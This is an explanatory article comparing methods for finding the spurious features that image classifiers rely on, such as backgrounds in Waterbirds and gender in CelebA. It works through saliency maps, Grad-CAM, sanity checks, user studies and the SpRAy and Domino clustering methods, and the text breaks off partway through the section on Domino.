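# Explaining why a classifier predicts a class: saliency, clustering, caption and concept methods compared for debugging

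## What an explanation must tell you when you debug a classifier

An image classifier assigns a picture to one of a fixed list of classes, such as "waterbird" and "landbird". Most classifiers today are neural networks, whose millions of adjustable numbers (the weights) are set by training on labelled examples. For each image, the network outputs one score per class, usually scaled so that the scores add up to one, and predicts the class with the highest score. A photograph of a gull might get 0.93 for waterbird and 0.07 for landbird, but these scores don't show whether the 0.93 came from the bill and wings or from the sea behind the bird.

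Debugging a classifier largely means finding out what its predictions rely on. The problem is usually a spurious correlation, a link between a class and something that does not define it. *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Koh and colleagues, 2019) describes such links as "misleading heuristics that work for most training examples but do not always hold". In a medical example from the survey *Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning* (Ye, Zheng and colleagues, 2024), networks meant to recognise pneumonia relied on metal tokens in chest X-rays from different hospitals instead of signs of the disease. Other authors use "shortcuts" or "dataset bias" to mean much the same thing.

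A spurious pattern is really present in the training images, and using it helps a classifier get more of them right. Ordinary training adjusts the weights to lower the average error over all training images, with no penalty for relying on the background. As Ye and colleagues explain, if the background is easier to learn than the bird, the network will favour the background. It is then likely to misclassify new images in which the pattern doesn't hold.

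### Waterbirds, and how a bad classifier gets a good score

Sagawa and colleagues built the Waterbirds dataset to study this. They cut birds out of an existing collection of bird photographs and pasted them onto water backgrounds (ocean or natural lake) or land backgrounds (bamboo or broadleaf forest). In the training set, 95% of waterbirds appear on water and 95% of landbirds appear on land. These images are called bias-aligned. The remaining 5% of each class, waterbirds on land and landbirds on water, are called bias-conflicting.

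Now suppose a classifier ignores the bird altogether and outputs "waterbird" whenever the background is water. Give it 100 waterbirds and 100 landbirds in the training proportions:

| Group | Images | Correct | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds on water (bias-aligned) | 95 | 95 | 100% |
| Landbirds on land (bias-aligned) | 95 | 95 | 100% |
| Waterbirds on land (bias-conflicting) | 5 | 0 | 0% |
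| Landbirds on water (bias-conflicting) | 5 | 0 | 0% |
| All | 200 | 190 | 95% |

A program that contains no information about birds scores 95%. On a set where half of the images in each class have each background, it scores 50%, which is chance level.

Worst-group accuracy reveals this. It is the lowest accuracy among the groups formed by pairing each class with each value of the spurious feature. Here there are four groups, and the background detector's worst-group accuracy is 0%.

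Real classifiers are less extreme than the background detector, but they can come close. Sagawa and colleagues trained a ResNet-50, a standard image network, in the ordinary way until it fitted the training set. Its average accuracy on test images was 97.3%, but its accuracy in the worst group was 60.0%. When they stopped training after one epoch (one pass through the training data), the figures were 93.8% and 6.7%, very close to the background detector's.

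The average barely changes because the failing groups are small. Waterbirds on land make up 56 of the 4,795 training images, or 1.2%. The Waterbirds test set has equal numbers of each background within a class, but Sagawa and colleagues weight their test average by the training proportions, so a classifier could miss every waterbird on land and lose only 1.2 points. Other weightings can give very different averages for the same model, so you need to know the weights to interpret an average on this dataset. In *Distributionally Robust Post-hoc Classifiers under Prior Shifts* (2023), an ordinary Waterbirds classifier scores 98.1% when the groups have their training weights, 88.1% when all groups count equally, and 70.7% in its worst group.

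The second running example is CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits. The task is to classify hair as blond or dark, and the spurious feature is gender, because few of the blond people are men. Blond men appear in only 1,387 of the 162,770 training images. The imbalance was already present in the original photographs. The ordinary classifier of Sagawa and colleagues reached 94.8% accuracy on average but 41.1% in the worst group, which is worse than random guessing. They found a similar gap in text. In a task of judging whether one sentence contradicts another, words like "never" and "nobody" are associated with contradiction in the training data, and accuracy was 82.5% on average but 65.7% in the worst group.

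The problem is also common outside datasets chosen to demonstrate it. For *Spuriosity Rankings* (2022), annotators inspected 5,000 pairings of a class with a visual feature in ImageNet, a photograph collection with 1,000 classes. They marked 630 pairings, across 357 classes, as spurious.

Waterbirds is a convenient but rather artificial example, with two classes and one planted shortcut that everybody already knows about. Success on it also does not reliably transfer to other benchmarks. *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks* (2024) compared methods for reducing the harm of spurious correlations and found that the best one on Waterbirds came second-worst on NICO++. Those methods repair classifiers rather than explain them, but the result is still a reason not to put too much weight on an explanation method that has only found the background shortcut in Waterbirds.

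You can compute worst-group accuracy only after someone has named the spurious feature and labelled the images for it. In a new project nobody has done that, so the explanation has to name the feature.

### Embeddings and CLIP

Nearly all the methods for getting that name work with embeddings. A network processes an image in stages, each of which outputs a list of numbers, and the image's embedding is one of these lists, typically from a late stage. If the numbers are treated as coordinates, each image is a point, and images that the network processes alike lie near each other. *Concept-Based Explanations in Computer Vision* (Lee, Mikriukov and colleagues, 2024) uses the common term "latent space" for the space that contains these points. Nearness is usually measured by cosine similarity, which is the sum of the products of matching entries in two lists, divided by the product of the lists'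 lengths as vectors. It is 1 when the lists point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. In the embedding of a classifier that relies on backgrounds, a gull in a forest may well lie closer to a woodpecker in a forest than to a gull at sea.

A classifier's own embedding contains no words, but CLIP can supply them. In *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) trained two networks together, one for images and one for texts, on 400 million image-text pairs from the internet. In each batch of N pairs, training raises the cosine similarity between the embeddings of each image and its own text, and lowers it for the other N² − N combinations. Afterwards, a photograph of a cat and the words "a photo of a cat" have similar embeddings, so this similarity can be used to measure how well a word fits an image. CLIP can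 also classify images without further training by embedding the name of each class and picking the one closest to the image.

Many explanation methods use CLIP as their measuring instrument, so it matters that CLIP has some of the same faults as the classifiers it measures. When Păduraru, Barbalau and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging Explainability and Embeddings*, had CLIP classify Waterbirds from the class names alone, it scored 84.2% on average but 35.2% in the worst group. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in Multi-modal Models during Fine-tuning* (2023) lists further cases on ImageNet, including baby pacifiers, where CLIP's accuracy differed by 62.1 points depending on whether a baby was present.

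### Sorting the errors

Most debugging begins by running the classifier on labelled images and separating the correct predictions from the wrong ones for each class. Two kinds of error need to be kept separate. For the class "ant", the classifier can miss an ant, for example by labelling it a bee or a spider, or it can predict "ant" for an image of something else. The missed ants can show what makes an ant hard for the classifier to recognise, and the other images can show what else leads it to predict "ant".

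With only two classes, the missed waterbirds and the false landbirds are the same photographs, but the explanation depends on what you compare them with. *Discovering and Mitigating Visual Biases through Keyword Explanation* (Kim, Mo and colleagues, 2023), whose method is called Bias-to-Text, compares the missed waterbirds with the waterbirds that the classifier got right. The keywords for what sets them apart are "forest" and "bamboo", listed under waterbird. *Say My Name* (Ciranni, Molinaro and colleagues, 2024) compares the images misclassified as landbirds with the correctly classified landbirds to find what they share, and lists "tree" and "forest" under landbird. On CelebA, the keyword for blond is "man" in Bias-to-Text and "woman" in *Say My Name*. Both describe the same fault, because "man" is the feature that makes the classifier miss blond hair and "woman" is the feature that goes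 with a prediction of blond. If you don't know how a method collects the errors, you can easily read its keywords as meaning the opposite.

The images should usually be ones held back from training, or training images run through an early checkpoint (a copy of the model saved partway through training) that still gets some of them wrong. A finished classifier may make too few errors on its training set. The classifiers that Sagawa and colleagues trained to the end got at least 99.9% right in every group of the training data, including the groups where they failed at test time, so there were almost no errors to sort.

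Held-back images can also contain too few errors to show what the classifier relies on. The makers of Waterbirds deliberately balanced its validation set, but they note that in a typical application you would just split off part of the training data at random. A random fifth of the Waterbirds training data would hold about 11 waterbirds on land. If the classifier got 60% of those right, you would have four or five errors from which to discover that it relies on the forest background. In the worst case, there would be none. Păduraru and colleagues object that every method that starts from errors needs counterexamples in the held-back data, and that these are often missing outside the standard benchmarks. For example, they found that a CLIP model further trained on ImageNet labels a peafowl "fire truck" when a firefighter stands next to it, a scene that hardly any validation set would include.

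Some apparent classifier errors are caused by wrong labels. Kim and colleagues found bees labeled "fly" in ImageNet, and *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) reports results on a "Corrected Waterbirds" with repaired labels. It helps to check misclassified images for wrong labels before trying to explain the errors.

### Three questions to put to any explanation

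An explanation is class-level if it describes how the classifier treats the class in general. You can test this by using the explanation to guess what the classifier will do with a photograph that played no part in producing it. "Waterbirds in front of a forest tend to come out as landbirds" passes because it lets you make a guess for any waterbird. A picture of one heron with the trees behind it marked in red fails because, even if it is accurate about that heron, it doesn't show whether trees matter for the other thousand or so waterbirds in the training set. You could look at fifty such pictures and generalize from them yourself, but the method would not have given you the class-level explanation.

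An explanation is human-readable, as the term is used here, if it is in words, so that a person does not first have to interpret pictures or numbers. One test is whether a colleague who has not seen any of the images could use the explanation to find ten new photographs that will fool the classifier. The colleague could do this with "forest, bamboo" but not with "cluster 3: 200 images, accuracy 47%", even if the second statement is true and covers the whole class. Ciranni and colleagues make this complaint about methods that sort images into biased and unbiased groups without naming the bias. Păduraru and colleagues add that a repair built on unnamed groups may leave the underlying fault in place, unseen. Heat maps are a borderline case because they are easy to look at, but two people may read the same red patch along a shoreline as "water" and "horizon" and so look for different photographs.

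The last of the three is whether you can get the explanation while the model is still training, early enough to act on it. An explanation passes if you can produce it from a checkpoint and data you already have, with enough of the run left to change something. For example, "This checkpoint labels waterbirds in forests as landbirds" passes if you learn it after the first epoch, but the same sentence fails, even if correct, if it comes from the finished classifier's errors on the final test set. On Waterbirds, the full runs of Sagawa and colleagues lasted 300 epochs, but the fault was already clear in their one-epoch experiment, where accuracy in the worst group was 6.7%. However, an explanation from a checkpoint describes only that checkpoint, and the finished model, with a worst-group accuracy of 60.0%, was a somewhat different classifier.

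### Why that is not enough

An explanation can pass all three tests and still be wrong. Suppose someone counts words in the captions of the training images, notices that "forest" goes with landbirds, and reports that the classifier relies on forests. The report covers a class, is in words, and was available before training began. But it would be the same for every classifier trained on those images. Sagawa and colleagues trained two kinds of model on the same Waterbirds images, one to minimise average error and the other to minimise the error of the worst group. After tuning, the worst-group accuracies were 63.7% and 91.4%, so the report about forests cannot be equally true of both.

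A faithful explanation describes what the classifier uses, not merely what seems plausible, and an explanation can answer all three questions without being faithful. Păduraru and colleagues distinguish a correlation in the dataset from one the classifier has learned, and object that methods working from dataset statistics can establish only the first. Methods that look inside the model can also be unfaithful. The experiments in *Visual-TCAV* (2024) used models trained with and without letter tags on the images, so the correct explanation was roughly known in advance, yet some heat maps still gave the wrong impression of whether the tag or the object mattered more. Readable explanations probably need the most suspicion, because people easily accept one that matches what they expect, such as "It looks at the forest" for Waterbirds, without checking it.

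Four families of methods are meant to provide such explanations. Saliency maps mark how much each part of an image contributed to a prediction. Clustering methods group images whose embeddings lie close together and look for groups on which the classifier performs unusually badly. Caption methods generate a description of each misclassified image and extract recurring words. Concept methods represent features such as "stripes" or "forest" in a model's embedding space and measure how a prediction depends on them.

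## Using saliency maps to find the pixels that matter

A saliency map usually appears as colours laid over the input image, often with red for the parts that mattered most. It explains one prediction at a time, which makes it a local explanation in the terms used by Bodria, Giannotti and colleagues in *Benchmarking and Survey of Explanation Methods for Black Box Models* (2021). A global explanation covers the overall logic of a model.

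The big practical advantage of a saliency map is that it doesn't require misclassified images. Even if your held-out images include no waterbirds on land, you can check whether the map for a correctly classified gull highlights the gull or the sea.

### The input gradient

The simplest saliency map is the gradient of a class score. If x is the image as a list of numbers and S(x) is the network's score for "waterbird", the map is ∂S/∂x. It has one value per pixel, which measures how fast the score changes when that pixel changes slightly. If raising a pixel's brightness by 0.01 raises the score by 0.03, the gradient there is 3. Computing the map takes one backward pass through the network, the same operation that training uses to adjust the weights.

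A gradient describes only the effect of small changes, so it can miss pixels that matter. Suppose the waterbird score rises with the blueness of a patch until blueness reaches 0.5, then stays flat. In an ocean photograph with blueness 0.8, the gradient is zero even though the blue patch produced the whole score. This is called saturation. Raw gradient maps also tend to look like scattered dots. SmoothGrad produces a cleaner map by adding random noise to many copies of the image and averaging their gradients.

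### Grad-CAM, worked on a small grid

Selvaraju, Das and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, moved the calculation from the pixels to the network's last convolutional layer. This layer consists of channels, each a small grid of numbers that are high wherever the network detects some pattern. ResNet-50 turns a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels into 2,048 channels of 7 by 7 cells.

Write A_k for channel k, y for the score of the class you want to explain, and Z for the number of cells in the grid. Grad-CAM first averages the gradients of y over all the cells of each channel, which gives the channel a single weight:

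w_k = (1/Z) Σ_ij ∂y/∂A_k^ij

It then multiplies each channel by its weight, adds the channels up cell by cell, and replaces negative results with zero:

M = max(0, Σ_k w_k A_k)

The example below applies the calculation to two channels on a 2×2 grid. The picture has a heron in the upper half and water in the lower half. Channel 1 responds mostly to ripples and channel 2 mostly to plumage, and the score is for the class "waterbird".

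| | Top left | Top right | Bottom left | Bottom right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Channel 1, activation | 0 | 1 | 4 | 3 |
| Channel 1, gradient | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| Channel 2, activation | 2 | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| Channel 2, gradient | −0.1 | −0.3 | −0.2 | −0.2 |
| Weighted sum | −0.4 | −0.3 | 2.0 | 1.3 |
| Final map | 0 | 0 | 2.0 | 1.3 |

The gradients of channel 1 average 0.5 and those of channel 2 average −0.2. The bottom-left cell is therefore 0.5 × 4 − 0.2 × 0 = 2.0, and the top-left cell is 0.5 × 0 − 0.2 × 2 = −0.4, which is set to zero. The resulting map highlights only the water, which appears as the familiar red blob when the map is enlarged to the size of the photograph.

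The last step discards the negative values in the top row, which were evidence against "waterbird". To see them, you have to make a second map for the "landbird" score.

In ResNet-50, the averaging step changes nothing because the network already averages each channel before its final layer, which makes the gradient the same in every cell. The cells of the weighted sum therefore add up exactly to the class score, apart from a constant. This useful property holds only for the last layer's grid. By that depth, each cell has taken in information from far outside its own square of the photograph, so a red cell over the water is strong but not conclusive evidence that the water affected the score.

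### Integrated gradients and relevance propagation

Integrated gradients deals with saturation by following the score along a path. You choose a baseline x̄ that stands for "no information", often a black image, and fade gradually from the baseline to the real image. Each pixel's value is its total change along the path times its average gradient on the way:

IG(x) = (x − x̄) × ∫₀¹ ∂S(x̄ + α(x − x̄))/∂x dα

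In the blueness example, the score rises from 0 to 1 as blueness goes from 0 to 0.8, so the average gradient is 1.25 and the patch gets 0.8 × 1.25 = 1, the full score. However, the result depends on the baseline. With a black baseline, a black pixel has x − x̄ = 0, so it gets no credit even if the network relies on it, as it might to recognize a cormorant.

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) distributes the class score backward through the network, layer by layer, until it reaches the pixels. If a unit has relevance 6 and two units below contributed 2 and 1 to its activation, a simple rule gives them 4 and 2. The rule has many variants, some of which treat positive and negative contributions differently, and they produce different saliency maps. One common variant gives the same result as multiplying the gradient by the input, at least in standard networks without constant terms.

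### Reading the maps of a Waterbirds classifier

A useful first step is to make saliency maps for "waterbird" on a few correctly classified photographs of waterbirds on water. Highlights on the bill and wings are reassuring, but highlights on the water are a sign that the classifier may be relying on the background. The next step is to make maps for "landbird" on photographs of waterbirds on land that the classifier mislabelled as landbirds. If it relies on backgrounds, these maps should highlight the land background, such as bamboo. Maps for "waterbird" on the same photographs show whether any pixels supported the correct class.

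Each Waterbirds image is a cut-out bird pasted onto a background, so the bird's outline is known and you can measure how much of a saliency map's heat falls on the background. This share is the heat outside the outline divided by the total heat. You can then compare it with the share of the image that the background covers. If the bird covers a fifth of the image, a map with evenly spread heat would have 80% of it on the background. In your own project, you would have to draw the outlines yourself.

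Even a perfect saliency map shows only where the important pixels are, so two people can interpret the same red shoreline differently. A classifier that uses a lake's blue colour and one that uses the texture of its ripples can produce the same map but have different bugs. The first would misclassify a grey lake, but the second might not. In *Concept Based Explanations and Class Contrasting*, Herdt and Otero Baguer (2025) consider this the more fundamental problem with heat maps, which show where a model detects something but not what it detects there.

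Saliency maps can't mark properties that belong to no particular pixels. Alqaraawi, Schuessler and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks*, point out that overall contrast, lighting and colour are such properties and can affect a prediction. They also found that maps for missed objects were nearly useless because they usually highlight very little. A map can't highlight a feature whose absence caused the error. It also doesn't show how much the score would fall if a highlighted region were removed, or how much the same feature will matter in another image.

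### From one image to a class

The obvious way to get a class-level explanation is to average the maps of all waterbirds. This fails when the feature moves about. Take two photographs, one with the bird on the left and water on the right, the other the reverse, and two classifiers, one that uses only the water and one that uses only the bird:

| | Uses water: left | Uses water: right | Uses bird: left | Uses bird: right |
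|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photograph 1 (bird left, water right) | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Photograph 2 (bird right, water left) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Average | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Each map separates the two classifiers perfectly, but the two classifiers' average maps are identical. Averaging does work for a feature that stays in the same place, such as a hospital's tag in the corner of every X-ray. For features that move, you could cluster the maps, as the SpRAy method does. You could also average the share of heat outside the bird, which doesn't depend on position, but this requires deciding in advance to measure the background.

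Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *DiffCAM*, bring a group of images into the calculation in another way. DiffCAM keeps Grad-CAM's weighted sum of channels but replaces the weights. You pick a reference group, and the weights come from comparing your image with that group. Let z be the image's embedding (here, the average of each channel), μ the mean embedding of the reference images, and S_v a matrix that records how much the reference images vary among themselves. Then

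w = S_v⁻¹ (z − μ)

A channel gets a high weight if the image's value on it is far from the group's average relative to how much the group varies. For example, a missed waterbird might have values of 5 and 3 on two uncorrelated channels where the reference waterbirds average 1 on both. If the group's variation is 8 on the first channel and 1 on the second, the weights are (5 − 1)/8 = 0.5 and (3 − 1)/1 = 2. The second channel gets four times the weight, although its difference from the average is half as large, because the reference birds vary much less on it.

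To debug a missed waterbird, the natural choice is to use correctly classified waterbirds as the reference. Li and colleagues did something similar with handwritten digits, comparing zeros that the network had misread, mostly as sixes, with the ordinary training zeros. The maps marked breaks in the loop and stray curves or dots, which are plausible causes of the errors.

Li and colleagues' numerical tests of DiffCAM are less directly useful. On chest X-rays, where boxes mark possible pneumonia, DiffCAM's maps matched the boxes with a score of 0.492 out of 1, against 0.467 for Grad-CAM. On ImageNet objects with a ResNet-50, the scores were 0.741 and 0.727. These scores are higher when a map lands on the object, so a faithful map of a classifier that relies on the background would score badly. When they instead covered the pixels each map highlighted and measured how far the prediction fell,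 DiffCAM did about as well as existing methods.

DiffCAM is also limited because its formula contains the embeddings but not the final layer, which turns embeddings into class scores. Replacing that layer with random numbers would leave the map unchanged. Li and colleagues present this independence from predictions as a strength, because the method then works on networks that have no classes. For someone debugging a classifier, however, the map shows how an image differs from its group in the network's embedding, which may or may not be what changed the prediction. A related paper, *Finer-CAM* (Zhang, 2025), presents a method that lets the user adjust how strongly the map concentrates on fine distinguishing details. Hiding the top 5% of the pixels it marked lowered the network's confidence more than hiding those marked by the methods it was compared with.

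### Does the map depend on the classifier at all?

A saliency map that highlights the bird in an image is weak evidence that the classifier relied on those pixels, because a program that only traces outlines would highlight the bird too. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) made this comparison in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* and found that an edge detector, which doesn't use the classifier, produced images strikingly similar to those from some published saliency methods.

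They then ran two tests. In the first, they replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, starting at the output layer and working down, and made new maps at each stage. A method that explains the network should give a very different map once the weights are random. In the second, they shuffled all the training labels and trained a network until it had memorised more than 95% of them. Its maps should differ from those of a network trained on the real labels.

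Adebayo and colleagues tested whether saliency maps change when the network is randomised. The plain gradient and Grad-CAM passed. Guided Backpropagation, which sets negative gradients to zero on the way back through the network, failed, and so did Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies Grad-CAM's map by Guided Backpropagation's map. The maps from both failing methods barely changed, however much of the network was randomised.

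Integrated gradients fell in between. After several blocks of an ImageNet network were given random weights, you could still make out the shape of a junco in the map. But the signs of the values were scrambled, and when the comparison included signs, the rank correlation with the original map dropped to zero almost immediately. The bird's outline shows up regardless of the weights because integrated gradients multiplies by the image itself. Many tools display the maps as absolute values, and in that form you can't tell a working network from a broken one by eye.

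Later papers qualified some of these results. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) repeated the checks and found that, for every method that leaves the gradients unmodified, the maps do change when the weights are randomized, though how much depends on how you draw the random numbers. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) argued that the outcome also depends on the images. If each photograph has one central object, a random network and a trained one may both produce a map of that object. Its experiments therefore used pictures with several objects, and networks trained to name a particular one. Guided Backpropagation also passed the checks in that setting.

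I don't think that shows Guided Backpropagation is reliable, because many real datasets, like the test, have images with one central object.

The randomisation check is now routine for new methods. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) uses it to support the maps of a new network design, and DiffCAM passes it too. Passing rules out only the worst failure, a map that doesn't depend on the network. *CASE* (2025) reports a subtler failure, in which Grad-CAM and other popular methods often highlight nearly the same region for a network's top two classes on an image. Some overlap is reasonable if one object supports both classes. But if the "waterbird" and "landbird" maps of a photograph both highlight the forest, you can't tell from them which class the forest made more likely.

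### Tests with planted bugs

To test whether saliency maps reveal a bug, you need a classifier with a known bug. In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) trained a small network to tell birds from dogs on a dataset that closely resembles Waterbirds, with every bird in front of a sky and every dog in front of a bamboo forest. When they showed the network backgrounds with no animal, it gave 97% of them the label paired with that background in training, so it had learned to use the background.

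They compared the maps of 15 methods with an ideal map that highlights only the background, using structural similarity, which is 1 for identical pictures and close to 0 for unrelated ones. Thirteen methods scored between 0.44 and 0.70, and two scored below 0.1. All 15 scored between 0.78 and 0.98 against a looser standard, which weights the ideal map by the method's own map of the empty background. One of the two worst methods rose from 0.075 to 0.98, so the looser standard probably overstates how well the methods work. Still, most of the maps did highlight the background.

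Saliency maps did much worse on other bugs. When Adebayo and colleagues flipped 10% of the training labels, the maps for mislabelled images were nearly the same as those from a network trained with the right labels (similarity 0.73 to 0.99). Several methods that alter the backward pass, including some forms of LRP, again produced maps that were insensitive to random weights in the upper layers.

The experimenters in the bird and dog test knew where to look. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) asked what happens when the user doesn't. They planted three signals in hand X-rays, knee X-rays and dog photographs: a small text tag, a pattern of stripes, and a blurred background. They classed a network as defective if adding a signal to an image of another class switched the prediction to the class linked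 to that signal more than 85% of the time, and as normal if this happened less than 10% of the time.

With the tag present, the defective networks' maps did mark it. The trouble is that the normal networks' maps marked it too. These are the similarities to a map with all its heat on the tag, for dog breeds:

| Method | Network that relies on the tag | Network that ignores the tag |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.71 | 0.76 |
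| SmoothGrad | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Guided Backpropagation | 0.88 | 0.81 |

With the plain gradient, the healthy network looked slightly more likely to be defective than the defective one did. The gap was wider on hand X-rays (0.65 against 0.56), but not wide enough to diagnose a single network with confidence. None of the methods reliably revealed the blur, even to someone who knew about it.

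Debugging is harder when the user has only images without the tag. Adebayo and colleagues compared the maps of defective and normal networks on such images and concluded that the maps would not alert the user to the defect. That conclusion is debatable, because for three of the four methods the similarity was only 0.32 to 0.42, which is mostly weak on their own scale, so the maps did differ. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) proposes another measure for the same situation and reaches a milder conclusion, that some explanations may be effective against unknown spurious correlations. But these differences don't help someone debugging a single classifier, who has no normal network to compare it with and can't see the tag in maps of images that lack it.

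The main results of the 2020 and 2022 experiments don't include Grad-CAM, the most widely used method that passed the 2018 checks, so they provide little evidence about it.

### What people learn from maps

Early results with users were encouraging. In the conference version of *Grad-CAM* (2017), untrained people who saw the maps could tell a stronger network from a weaker one even when both made the same predictions. In another study, participants lost trust in a classifier that used snow to tell wolves from huskies once they saw the explanations. Alqaraawi and colleagues caution that this task had only two classes and an obvious bias. Waterbirds also has two classes and an obvious bias, since almost anyone will recognise a heat map that highlights the sea as a problem.

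Their own study used a harder task. They recruited 64 people with a technical background and asked them to predict whether a network would detect a cat or a horse in 14 new photographs. For each photograph, participants saw 12 similar training images with the network's results, and half also saw LRP maps of those images. Participants who saw the maps were right 60.7% of the time, compared with 55.1% for those who didn't. The difference only just reached statistical significance (p = 0.045), and guessing would give about 50%.

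Participants overestimated the network, expecting it to be right in 67.3% of cases when it was right in 42.9%. Across all groups, they correctly predicted only 36.7% of its errors, though Alqaraawi and colleagues warn that the study was not designed to compare types of error. The maps also changed which features people named. Features that a map can highlight, such as legs and ears, made up 83.9% of those named by people with maps and 54.6% of those named by people without them. People with maps mentioned background and colour less often, which is a concern if the bug involves the background.

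Studies with planted bugs gave similar results. In the 2020 debugging tests, 54 people rated from 1 to 5 whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for sale. With gradient or SmoothGrad maps, the median rating was 2 for a classifier that relied on spurious backgrounds and 4 for a sound one. With integrated gradients, it was 3 for both. The maps made people doubt the flawed classifier, but some still recommended it. For the other bugs, participants mostly ignored the maps and judged the classifiers by their wrong labels.

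In the 2022 study, only half of the 200 participants received a warning about possible spurious signals. The median rating for a defective network was 4 without an explanation and 3 with SmoothGrad maps. It was also 3 among participants who had been warned.

### Maps for a suspicion you already have

Defenders of saliency maps reply that these tests measure the wrong thing, and that maps help once you know what to look for. Adebayo and colleagues largely agree. In 2022 they advised that a map can confirm that a classifier relies on a visible signal if you choose images that contain the signal and compute the map for the class associated with it. To check whether a Waterbirds classifier relies on forest backgrounds, for example, you would compute the map for the "landbird" score on photographs that show forest.

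This reply has two weaknesses: knowing about the signal did not lead the SmoothGrad users to reject the defective network, and a visible tag attracts heat even when the network ignores it. It therefore helps to make the same maps for a network you have good reason to think is sound, perhaps one trained on balanced backgrounds. If the forest lights up there too, the heat is weak evidence that the suspect network relies on the forest.

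Once you can name the feature, you can often test it without a saliency map. The 85% threshold in the 2022 study came from such a test, which added the signal to images and counted how many predictions switched. Pasting herons onto forest backgrounds and counting how many predictions switch to "landbird" directly measures how much the classifier relies on the background, and gives a number for the whole class.

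Maps still have an advantage when you can't edit the feature cleanly, as with a subtle pattern in lung tissue. They also take little enough compute that you can save twenty photographs containing the suspected feature and map them again at every checkpoint during training. Some researchers track how such maps change from epoch to epoch. A person still has to suspect the feature first, which is why methods such as ViG-Bias combine maps with techniques that find groups of failures or describe them in words.

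## Using clustering to find images that fail together

You can use clustering without first suspecting a particular feature. A program sorts images into groups of similar ones, and you look through a few groups instead of thousands of photographs. The meaning of a group depends on what the program compared. If it compared heatmaps, the classifier seems to judge the images in a group in the same way, rightly or wrongly. If it compared embeddings, the images in a group have similar content, and you look for groups with many errors.

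### Clustering heatmaps with SpRAy

Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, introduced SpRAy (spectral relevance analysis), which clusters the heatmaps of one class at a time:

1. Compute an LRP heatmap for every image in the class.
2. Shrink each heatmap to a grid of 20 by 20 cells by adding up the relevance in each cell, so that 400 numbers describe an image.
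3. Link each heatmap to the few others most similar to it, and find groups with many links inside and few to the outside.
4. Look at the images in each group.

The third step is spectral clustering. Let W be the matrix of links, with a 1 wherever two heatmaps are linked, and let D be a diagonal matrix with each heatmap's number of links. The number of zero eigenvalues of L = D − W equals the number of completely separate groups. For example, if there are four heatmaps, with A linked to B and C to D, the eigenvalues are 0, 0, 2 and 2, so there are two groups. If you add a weak link of strength 0.1 between B and C, the eigenvalues become 0, 0.10, 2 and 2.10. Only one is now exactly zero, but the jump after the second value (the eigengap) still suggests two groups. Lapuschkin and colleagues used a normalised version of L, which works in the same way.

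"Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn" applied SpRAy to two classifiers on PASCAL VOC 2007, a benchmark of 9,963 photographs with 20 classes of object. One was a neural network and the other a Fisher vector classifier, an older design. They had almost the same average precision on horses (81.6% and 80.5%), so the scores gave no reason to suspect either.

The Fisher vector classifier's horse heatmaps fell into four groups. In one, the heat was on the horse and rider, and in another it was on hurdles and other parts of a show-jumping course. In the other two, it was on a source tag, a small copyright notice near the bottom of the photograph. About a fifth of the horse pictures had this tag, all from one horse-themed website. When Lapuschkin and colleagues removed the tag from a horse photograph, the classifier no longer recognised the horse. When they pasted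 it onto a picture of a sports car, the classifier predicted "horse".

The researchers who developed SpRAy had already found the tag by looking at individual heatmaps, so the better evidence for the method is what it found in the aeroplane heatmaps. The network needs square inputs, so the researchers had padded the photographs at the edges, and in aeroplane pictures the padding was mostly plain blue sky. The network had learned to use this padding, and changing it strongly affected the network's output. The researchers had missed this reliance on padding when they inspected heatmaps for all 20 classes by hand.

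SpRAy does not need misclassified images; it grouped the tagged horses even though the classifier had labelled them correctly. Its groups also depend on the classifier. When Lapuschkin and colleagues clustered the horse photographs themselves instead of their heatmaps, the groups reflected scene and colour. The neural network's horse heatmaps formed one large group, with no separate cluster for the tag.

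Like the heatmaps, SpRAy shows only where the heat is. The tag ended up in two groups because it sits in a different place in portrait and landscape pictures. In Waterbirds, where the visible water can be on either side of the bird, SpRAy might well produce a "heat on the left" group and a "heat on the right" group, and you would have to notice for yourself that both contain water. A follow-up, *Finding and Removing Clever Hans* (2019), adapts SpRAy to larger datasets by plotting the images on a two-dimensional map, but a person still has to inspect the map and name what the images in a group share.

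### Clustering embeddings with Domino

*Domino* (Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues, 2022) clusters embeddings and lets the classifier's errors influence the clusters. It requires labelled images held back from training and predictions for them, but no access to the classifier's weights.

The first step is to embed every image with CLIP. The second is to fit a mixture model, which treats the data as coming from several overlapping clusters. Each cluster has a typical embedding with some spread around it, a distribution of true labels and a distribution of predictions. Fitting the model means choosing all of these to maximise the log-likelihood

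ℓ = Σ_i log Σ_j P(S_j) · P(z_i | S_j) · P(y_i | S_j)^γ · P(ŷ_i | S_j)^γ

Here i indexes the images and j indexes the clusters. P(S_j) is the share of images in cluster j, z_i is the embedding of image i, y_i is its true label, and ŷ_i is the classifier's prediction for it.

The exponent γ is the weight on errors. Without extra weight, the label and prediction would hardly affect the clusters, because they add only two numbers to an embedding of a hundred or more. Eyuboglu and colleagues report that appending the classifier's loss to the embedding often fails for this reason. They set γ to 10, which is like counting each label and prediction ten times.

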